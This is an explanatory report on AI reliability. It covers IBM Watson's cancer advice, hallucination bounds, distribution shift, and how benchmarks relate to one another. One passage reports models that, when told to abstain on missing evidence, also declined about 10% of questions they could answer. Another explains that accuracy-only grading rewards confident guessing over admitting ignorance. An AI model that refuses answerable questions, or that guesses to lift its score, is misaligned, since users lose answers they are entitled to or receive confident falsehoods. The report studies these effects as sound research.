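# Reliability of AI in high-stakes uses: why skill in one domain does not guarantee correct answers in another

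## The argument and the terms it needs

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which it consistently does what its developers and users intend under the conditions in which it is used. The subject has drawn attention because AI systems can do well at one task and poorly at another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. Such unevenness does little harm in a game, but it matters in a high-stakes use, where a wrong output can lead to the loss of life, health, liberty or a large sum of money. Hospitals, courts and carmakers often know a system mainly from its successes elsewhere, and have to decide how well those successes predict its reliability in their own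 work.

### Watson, from quiz show to cancer clinic

In 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two strongest players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* put the audience at 15 million. According to Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*, IBM used the broadcasts to gauge how well its technology answered questions on a very wide range of topics.

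That May, Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) reported on Watson's next use, in medicine. It described a case in which Watson received a patient's details one at a time: blurred vision, a family history of arthritis, a home in Connecticut. Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with a stated confidence of 73%. The article described diagnosis as not "really that much different from answering a trivia question", but also noted that 80% confidence, which was enough for Watson to risk money on a quiz answer, leaves a one in five chance that a diagnosis is wrong.

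Watson's engineers did not expect its quiz skill to carry over to health care by itself. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) described the steps needed to adapt the system. Barborak, Buchanan and colleagues built a further system, WatsonPaths, which splits a patient summary into parts and asks Watson smaller questions about each.

Watson for Oncology, the product that reached hospitals, worked differently again. The fullest account is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York decided what the system should recommend for patients with given characteristics. Watson searched the medical literature only for papers to attach to the doctors' recommendations. STAT's reporters sat in on a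 session about bladder cancer, where three oncologists had to sort treatments into green (recommended), orange (an alternative) and red (not recommended). One of them objected that for some cases there was no evidence to go on. Watson passed on these doctors' preferences, and its training took no account of which patients lived longer.

Watson won *Jeopardy!* by finding answers in a mass of text, but that ability contributed little to choosing treatments. This makes Watson a weaker example than its fame suggests, because the quiz show system and the clinical system shared little besides the name. A clean example would be a single system that excels at one task and fails at another.

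Most studies of Watson for Oncology compared its recommendations with the choices of local doctors. A Danish hospital found agreement in about 33% of cases and dropped the system; elsewhere the figure reached 96% for some cancers. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 66.9% agreement for 175 patients, with agreement on 21 of 24 patients at stage I and 8 of 17 at stage IV. But agreement is a poor measure of whether a recommendation is correct, because disagreement can have causes other than medical error. South Korean researchers found that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer, and *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites Chinese results in which money was the main reason for disagreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies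 covering 2,463 patients in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, but they too measured agreement with hospital teams.

Reports of outright errors came in July 2018, when STAT obtained internal IBM slides. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes one example, in which Watson recommended that a patient with severe bleeding receive a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* says the slides attributed the errors to training with a few hypothetical cases and a few specialists' advice,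 though STAT's earlier article mentions later sessions with real cases. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote that no patients were harmed and quoted IBM's reply that this was not "an accurate or timely representation". Morris also dated the allegations to two years earlier, while Nextgov and KFF Health News both date the documents to 2017.

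In another often-quoted Watson failure, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved its own Watson project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, after spending $62.1 million. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that an audit found the centre had skirted procurement rules. That is a fault of the project and has no bearing on whether any recommendation was right. But Lynda Chin, who led the work, also said that Watson itself had great difficulty with the acronyms, shorthand and errors in real medical records. Quiz clues are written in clean, edited prose, so they would never have exposed this problem.

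### Capability, reliability and failure

Capability is how well a system can do a set of tasks, at its best or on average. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Reliability, as defined above, is about consistency in use. Engineers define it more strictly as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that this stricter definition can yet apply to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database. Nobody can list in advance the demands an agent will face, and the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure. The researchers instead measure whether an agent gets the same result on a second run, whether it still succeeds when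 the request is reworded, whether it can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and how much harm its failures do.

Two systems with the same capability can differ in reliability. For example, one agent might always succeed on the same 60% of its tasks, while another succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but not from the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them. Rabanser and colleagues grant that this distinction would not matter for a perfectly accurate system, which would also be consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

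A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, such as answers given, miles driven or hours run. "Multiple examples" of unsafe advice doesn't give a rate, because it leaves out the total number of recommendations. Five bad recommendations in fifty would be a very different finding from five in fifty thousand. Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-handling agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. The first misnames a folder when it fails, while the second has permanently deleted shared documents. Their failure rates are identical, but the second agent's failures are more severe.

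A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If Watson was well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 diagnoses it gave with 73% confidence were correct. Abstention means declining to answer, or handing the case to a person, when unsure. A *Jeopardy!* contestant abstains by not buzzing in. Calibration alone is not enough for good abstention. A system that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to decide which cases to hand over.

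### The argument in four steps

1. Systems complex enough for open-ended work err at some rate above zero.
2. A test in one domain samples cases from that domain only.
3. High-stakes uses differ from such tests in the cases they present, the conditions they impose and the cost of an error.
4. So success in the tests does not establish that the failure rate in the use is acceptable.

The conclusion is about evidence, and it depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 establishes that the error rate can't be assumed to be zero, so somebody has to find out what it is. That premise needs the word "open-ended" because computers can be perfect at some tasks. They have played perfect checkers since 2007, which is possible because checkers, unlike the work of a cancer clinic, is a closed game with fixed rules.

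Premise 2 is about sampling. A test score estimates how well a system handles cases like those in the test, so adding ten thousand more quiz clues would make the estimate more precise only for quiz clues.

A defender of the system should challenge premise 3, because it can be true to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system learned from, or was tested on, and the cases it meets in use. For Watson for Oncology, this difference varied by country. A hospital executive in Taipei expected its advice to be useful there because Taiwan follows the same guidelines as the United States, while the Danish doctors complained that it relied too heavily on American studies. If a developer tests a system on a random sample of the cases a hospital will give it, under that hospital's conditions, premise 3 no longer holds and the argument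 has little force.

What counts as "acceptable" also depends on the use. A 73% chance of Lyme disease is helpful as the first entry in a list of possible diagnoses that a doctor will check with a blood test, but it is inadequate as a final diagnosis.

Skill in one domain does not guarantee skill in another, but it is some evidence of it, because abilities correlate across domains. People often overlook this and take the argument to prove more than it does. Some Go programs that beat champions also lose to weak opponents, so the evidence is limited, but a buyer who knew nothing else about two systems could sensibly prefer the one with the better exam results.

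The argument does not show that AI is always less reliable than people. It makes no comparison with people, and its premises apply to them as well, since a surgeon's exam marks do not establish her complication rate. Finding out who errs less requires counting the errors of both on comparable cases, as researchers have done with driverless cars and human drivers. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Without Watson, patients would have relied on the judgment of a generalist with little or no cancer training. A manager whose company owned most of the hospital said these patients benefited. That claim deserves some caution given his company's stake, but the doctors may well have done better with a flawed system than with none.

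### "Will eventually fail"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compiled an early list of AI failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The list runs from the General Problem Solver's failure to solve real-world problems in 1959 to a champion-level Go program's loss of a single game in 2016, and includes a false nuclear alarm in 1983. The paper generalises from these cases that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." From this it predicts, among other things, that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a real doctor would not.

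The catalogue cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because its compilers picked the entries by hand, kept only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and had no count of successes. They see an exponential trend in the dates, but the use of AI and press interest in it were also growing over those years. Among its milestones of progress, the paper describes Watson, after its appearance on *Jeopardy!*, as "capable of mastering any domain of knowledge", an inference that the paper's own list of failures gives reason to doubt.

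Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admit that their generalisation "may seem trivial", and arithmetic shows why. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows, for any *p* above zero. The first failure takes ten uses on average if *p* is one in ten, and a billion if *p* is one in a billion. Both systems "will eventually fail", as will human pharmacists, so the claim doesn't help a regulator choose between the two systems. No run of successes could refute it either, because the paper's advice about a security system that has not yet failed is to "just wait longer".

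The argument does rule out *p* = 0, which has some practical use because a plan that works only if the system never errs is a bad plan. This may be enough for Yampolskiy, whose main concern is a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, whose single failure could leave no chance of recovery. Even then, the error rate determines how long people have before the first failure. A system that makes a million decisions a day would run for nearly three years on average before failing if it fails once in a billion decisions, but only a day if it fails once in a million.

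A later paper, *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Yampolskiy, 2019), shifts from predicting failures to classifying them, so that developers can match responses to types of failure and assess risks beforehand. It cites a finding that at more than two-thirds of companies, an IT project is more likely to fail than succeed. MD Anderson's trouble with procurement counts as an IT project failure, and counting such cases as wrong answers would make AI look less accurate than it is.

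### A million decisions

Even a system that is right 99.9% of the time can be expected to make 1,000 errors in a million decisions (1,000,000 × 0.001). The harm they do depends on how severe they are and who, if anyone, catches them. Suppose, for illustration, that one error in a hundred is severe, and that this share is the same among the errors nobody catches.

| Arrangement | Errors that take effect | Severe ones |
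|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 1,000 | 10 |
| A reviewer catches half | 500 | 5 |
| A reviewer catches 90% | 100 | 1 |
| The system hands 20,000 doubtful cases to people | 400 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the doubtful cases include 800 of the 1,000 errors and that people get 1% of the 20,000 doubtful cases wrong. That leaves 200 errors by the system and 200 by people. This is worse than the good reviewer's result, but that reviewer has to stay alert through a million outputs, 99.9% of them correct, which is hard to do. Bengio and colleagues note that users tend to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically. Specialists use the term "automation bias" for the general habit of accepting a machine's output when one should question it. A coding assistant whose user reads every suggestion belongs somewhere in the middle rows, and an unattended agent that issues refunds belongs in the first.

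A system that makes 1,000 errors in a million cases is an improvement if people would make 5,000 errors of similar severity on the same cases, but not if they would make 200. The errors may also share a cause. If they were independent, the total would rarely differ from 1,000 by more than about 60, but a single flaw, such as a wrong rule about one drug, can affect every patient who takes that drug, in every hospital that runs the software, before anyone notices.

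## Theory: why a well-trained system still makes errors

A system trained well on error-free data can still make errors, and researchers have several mathematical explanations for this. These explanations are relevant to two premises of the argument above: that systems for open-ended work make errors at some rate, and that a test score may not hold once the cases change. Each explanation rests on assumptions, and the best-known results are narrower than their titles suggest.

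### Producing true statements and recognising them

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text by fitting a probability distribution to a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then adjust the model to make it more helpful and accurate, which is called post-training. A "hallucination" is a plausible but false statement from the model.

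*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The proof assumes a finite set of plausible statements, divided into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors, and training text that contains only valid statements. The pretrained model gives each statement a probability, and *err* is the total probability it gives to statements in *E*, which is the chance that a statement it generates is false.

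A second error rate comes from using the same model as a judge. The judge sees a mixture, half of it from the training text and half picked at random from the errors, and has to sort one from the other. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share of the mixture that it misjudges is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". Then

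err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, take all the statements the judge accepts, and compare the probability the model gives them with the share of the training text they make up. The difference is δ.

In the proof, if the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes generate it. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and so at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total. But if those statements make up a third of the training text and δ is small, the model must put about a third of its probability on statements the judge rejects, and nearly all of that must fall on errors. Both kinds of misjudgment therefore lead to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind can occur in only half of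 the mixture.

A model can still have an error rate of zero on hard material if δ is large, as when it answers "I don't know" to everything. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better.

### Facts that appear only once

The judge does well where the truth follows a pattern, as in spelling, but badly on facts like a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already quantified such cases using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. It states that the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once.

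Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated model gives dates for such people about as often as the source does, and for each of them there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. So it should be wrong on about 20% of birthdays or more. The 2025 paper's exact version, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

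err ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears once and *N* is the number of statements. With *s* = 0.20, *N* = 100 million and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18%. With a million statements it is only about 8%, so the round figure of 20% is a limit for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated models do scarcely worse than *s*, which means that nobody can raise this minimum by much.

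These results do not cover what Kalai and Vempala call systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them. They also do not cover facts that the training text repeats, which is why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Kalai and Vempala point out that this second exception includes references. Real books and articles appear in many catalogues and bibliographies, so there is no statistical need for a model to make up titles. Invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination, must therefore have another cause, perhaps the model's limited capacity.

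Some errors come from a poor model and disappear with a better one. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. The letter-counting error and the birthday error look alike to a user, but a better model is less likely to fix the birthday error, so a list of AI errors is not enough to show which limits are permanent.

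The bounds also apply only to calibrated models, and mainly to models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. Post-training can lower the hallucination rate while making calibration worse, and both papers reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training can reduce hallucination, but much of it remains. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing.

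Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Both answer 60 with complete confidence and get them all right. On each of the other 40, their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. The first model abstains on those 40, while the second guesses and, on average, gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Points for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
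| −3 | 60 | −20 |

The guesser scores higher under the usual grading, although it gave its users 30 wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is better than the zero for abstaining only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 75% confidence for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9.

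Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining. The researchers also compare two real models that resemble the pair in the table. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as students do in an exam.

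The arithmetic is indisputable, and the researchers call their proof of it trivial. The causal claim, that hallucination persists because developers choose models by their leaderboard scores, is plausible but harder to establish. Nobody has published a comparison of two otherwise identical frontier models trained under the two grading schemes. The scheme also treats all wrong answers as equally severe, a simplification the 2025 paper acknowledges.

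### When the cases change

So far the model has faced questions from the same source as its training text. The standard theory of distribution shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who studied classifiers, systems that sort cases into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and then has to serve a new user. In plain form, their first bound is

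error in use ≤ error in testing + distance between the two sets of cases + disagreement about the right answers

The distance is twice the largest difference between a group of cases' share in testing and its share in use. The last term covers cases that look the same in testing and in use but call for different answers. Patients assessed by Watson for Oncology in Korea are an example, if the best treatment for a patient depends on what the insurer will pay for under Korean rules.

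Suppose a classifier has a 2% error rate in testing. In use, nine patients in ten resemble the test cases, and the tenth belongs to a group that was absent from the test. The distance is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so even if the right answers never differ, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is no higher than 22%. The actual rate will be between 1.8%, if the classifier gets every new patient right, and 11.8%, if it gets them all wrong. The bound is therefore loose, and a system may still perform well when the distance is too large for the bound to guarantee it.

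Quiz show questions and cancer clinic cases do not overlap, so the distance between the two domains is at its maximum of 2. The bound then places no useful limit on the error rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. In this mathematical sense, skill in one domain does not guarantee skill in another.

Nobody can reliably estimate this distance from a finite sample, so Ben-David and colleagues proved a second bound with a narrower distance, which counts only differences that could make two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. A related quantity is easy to estimate by training another classifier to tell the test cases from the cases in use. If it can't, the two sets are close. A hospital could do this with its own records before anyone has labelled them with the right diagnoses. The second bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type can achieve on the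 original and new cases. If that error is high, no amount of training on the original cases will produce a good classifier for the new ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* finds the same terms throughout this family of results, and the 2020 survey treats the error on the original cases and the distance as unavoidable terms in such bounds.

For large neural networks, the second bound is more useful for explaining errors than for predicting their rate. It includes an allowance for sampling error that grows with the complexity of the classifiers, measured by their VC dimension. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled cases from each domain, that allowance alone is more than 20, or 2,000%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound gives a hospital no useful limit on how often the system will be wrong.

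### Equal scores, different behaviour

Distribution shift causes errors when the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another problem, which can arise even when the training data suits the task. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning cases from the same source that developers set aside for testing. Similarly, two equations in three unknowns have many solutions, and the equations give no basis for choosing one.

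Suppose every diseased lung in a hospital's training images shows both a dark patch and a blurred edge, and healthy lungs show neither. One model may learn to rely on the patch and another on the edge. Both score perfectly on held-out images from that hospital. If only the patch indicates disease, the second model will misdiagnose healthy patients whose lungs show a blurred edge, and testing on the original hospital's images could not have revealed this difference between the models.

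The researchers, most of them at Google, tested for this by training the same model several times and changing only an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. The resulting models scored about the same on held-out data. But their results differed on stress tests, which use specially chosen cases such as particular groups of patients, images from a different instrument, or pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. The team found this in every application it examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

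Underspecification differs from an ordinary mismatch between training data and real use because models trained in the same way can behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues describe an ordinary mismatch in a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any model trained well on those photographs would learn to use the ink, since it reflects the doctor's suspicion, so retraining from a new random seed would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, retraining may remove the fault or introduce a new one. If a hospital has tested one version of a model, an equal score for the next version is therefore weaker grounds for trusting it than the hospital might suppose.

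This does not mean that high-scoring models generally behave badly in use. One of the models that score equally well may rely on the right features, and the researchers suggest that training could be steered towards it without lowering the test score. Their experiments predate today's chatbots and agents, but the reasoning applies to any type of model whose test doesn't examine the relevant behaviour. Hospital models that failed at new sites may have had either problem, or both.

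### Gaps that users cannot see

Even within one domain, a system can answer one question correctly and get a similar one wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines what this unevenness means for a user who can't see it. In its model, all tasks lie along a line. The system knows the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap.

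He illustrates the consequence with a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, while the gap around a typical task averages 2/λ. This makes the expected squared error on a typical task 1/(3λ), double the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. A benchmark that draws too many of its questions from well-covered regions will overstate how well a system performs for its users.

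Larger models correspond to a higher λ. Doubling λ halves the error but leaves the relative unevenness the same, just as people crossing a bridge with spans of 1 and 4 metres still spend 80% of their time on the longer ones. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that coverage is random. A developer who finds the widest gaps and fills them first would reduce the unevenness too, and Gans treats this "regularity" as a separate goal for investment. He also assumes that the right answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path so jagged that nearby questions can have quite different answers. He chose Brownian motion for mathematical convenience and does not fit the model to data from any AI system. The model is most useful for distinguishing average quality from the reliability of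 the particular answer a user receives.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) looks for the origin of uneven competence in networks small enough to check completely. In each round, the network receives a board of numbers, and the sum in one slot determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The switch's position sets the odds for the next board's category, which the network has to predict.

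On ordinary sequences, three trained networks came within about 0.0003 bits of the correct odds on average, while a predictor that uses only the current board is off by 0.0135 bits. Tsiokos then constructed awkward sequences, in which up to eight neutral boards follow a high or low one. On the worst of these, the networks' predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the odds with the switch on and with it off. He also tested a later set of three networks on all 24,435 possible boards. They misclassified 473 in total, and 433 of those had sums within one unit of a boundary between categories, although such boards make up less than 4% of all boards.

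Well-trained systems still make errors partly because of what their training task rewards. Tsiokos could read the sum the task used from a trained network's internal state on 97–98% of boards. For the four sums the task never used, the rate fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after it. Further training could also destroy an existing skill. He took networks that computed all five sums exactly and trained them on the prediction task alone. After a single update, they got only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 boards right.

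The bounds on arbitrary facts cannot explain these errors, because the task follows a fixed rule. Gaps in coverage cannot fully explain them either, because feeding a network's own computed sums into its prediction cut misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17 with identical training data. But the networks have only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 large errors he diagnosed. The constructed sequences show that failures exist, but not how common they are. It is not yet known whether large models develop gaps in the same way.

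### What abstention costs

A system that is allowed to decline questions can avoid ever being wrong. Kalai and colleagues raise this objection to their own bounds. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, accordingly calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable. The objection is correct, so the bounds do not prove that AI must always give some wrong answers.

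Abstaining avoids errors but leaves questions unanswered. In the birthday example, about 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays the system has never seen. It can guess and get nearly all of those wrong, abstain on all of them and make no errors, or guess on some and abstain on the rest. In each case, wrong answers and unanswered questions together make up about 20% of all questions. Only new information, for example from a search of public records, can lower that total.

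*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats the same trade-off as a problem in the theory of computation. A program that always abstains is never wrong, so the problem is how much a program can answer without ever being wrong. Mathematicians have proved that, for some pairs of sets, no program can sort every member of one from every member of the other. If a program always either answers or abstains, and its answers about such a pair are never wrong, it must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer, however much data or computing power it has.

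In practice, systems also abstain on questions they could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports a 2026 experiment that instructed two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to abstain when evidence was missing. The instruction eliminated hallucinations, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they had enough evidence to answer. Kalai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in four stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

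Gans's model helps show when it is worth handing tasks to someone or something else. Suppose a system is just reliable enough that a user who can't see its gaps breaks even by relying on it for everything. A user who can see the gaps, and uses the system only where it helps, gains about a third of what a perfect system would provide. By the model's formulas, that user hands off about 38% of tasks. This share rises with the stakes. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its estimated chance of being right is above 99%, and somebody must deal with the rest.

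A system can also err in deciding when to abstain. When it sorts cases into those it can handle and those it can't, it is classifying them, so the limits on classifiers apply to that decision too. Its developers will have set the confidence threshold on familiar cases, and if a patient differs from those cases, that difference may cause both a wrong answer and high confidence in it.

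## Whether skill in one domain predicts skill in another

AI models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. This is the best evidence against this report's argument, because if a single ability explains all the scores, success in mathematics is a good reason to expect success in medicine or law. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' results on about 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was only slightly lower between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) than between benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

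A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models it equals

1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in mathematics and 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 in coding. Then *D* is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The two rankings put eight of the ten possible pairs of models in the same order. In a large group whose scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 corresponds to about three pairs in four. A buyer who knew only two models' mathematics scores would therefore pick the better coder about three times in four, against two in four for a coin toss.

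### Why the scores agree so well

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, and one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). If five new models all beat five old ones at both mathematics and coding, but the two rankings are unrelated within each generation, the rank correlation across all ten is still 0.76. A company choosing among the five new models would learn nothing about their coding from their mathematics scores.

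Model size can have the same effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models and found that the dominant factor behind the scores appeared to be a proxy for size. Large models outperform small ones on most tasks, but knowing this is little help when choosing between two large models.

Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison had only five models in common, which makes their correlations less certain. Two random rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance could easily produce one such result, but it is unlikely to explain a high median across about a hundred pairs.

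Researchers also look for a common ability with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first component, that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. Epoch AI calls this component general capability.

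Half is a large share for one dimension, but a model can still do much better or worse on a particular benchmark than its general capability would suggest. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found signs that this share is falling. He split models by release date, which removes much of the effect of age. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that specialise in reasoning. The later figure is weak evidence because four models can differ in only three independent directions, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the skills had nothing in common.

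### What is left after general capability

After Epoch AI removed the general component, most of the remaining variation looked like noise. The exception was a smaller component, of borderline statistical significance, with high weights on tasks such as office work and computer use, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" and took it as a sign of what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

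Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for a use that few developers have worked on, such as treating a rare cancer. In the deep world, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at treating the cancer, while in the contingent world somebody has to work on cancer treatment separately. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

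The newest models also rank differently in different subjects. Lee calculated separate index scores for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it "bad at software engineering" in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

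GPT-6 Astra is also a clearer example of uneven skill than Watson, because the same model took both tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that the model had a hallucination rate of 51% on its knowledge benchmark. This means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of abstaining, not that half of all its answers were false. The previous model's rate was 92%, so OpenAI had made progress, but a user with an obscure question still could not infer from the mathematics score that the model would admit ignorance.

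### Training in mathematics and its effects elsewhere

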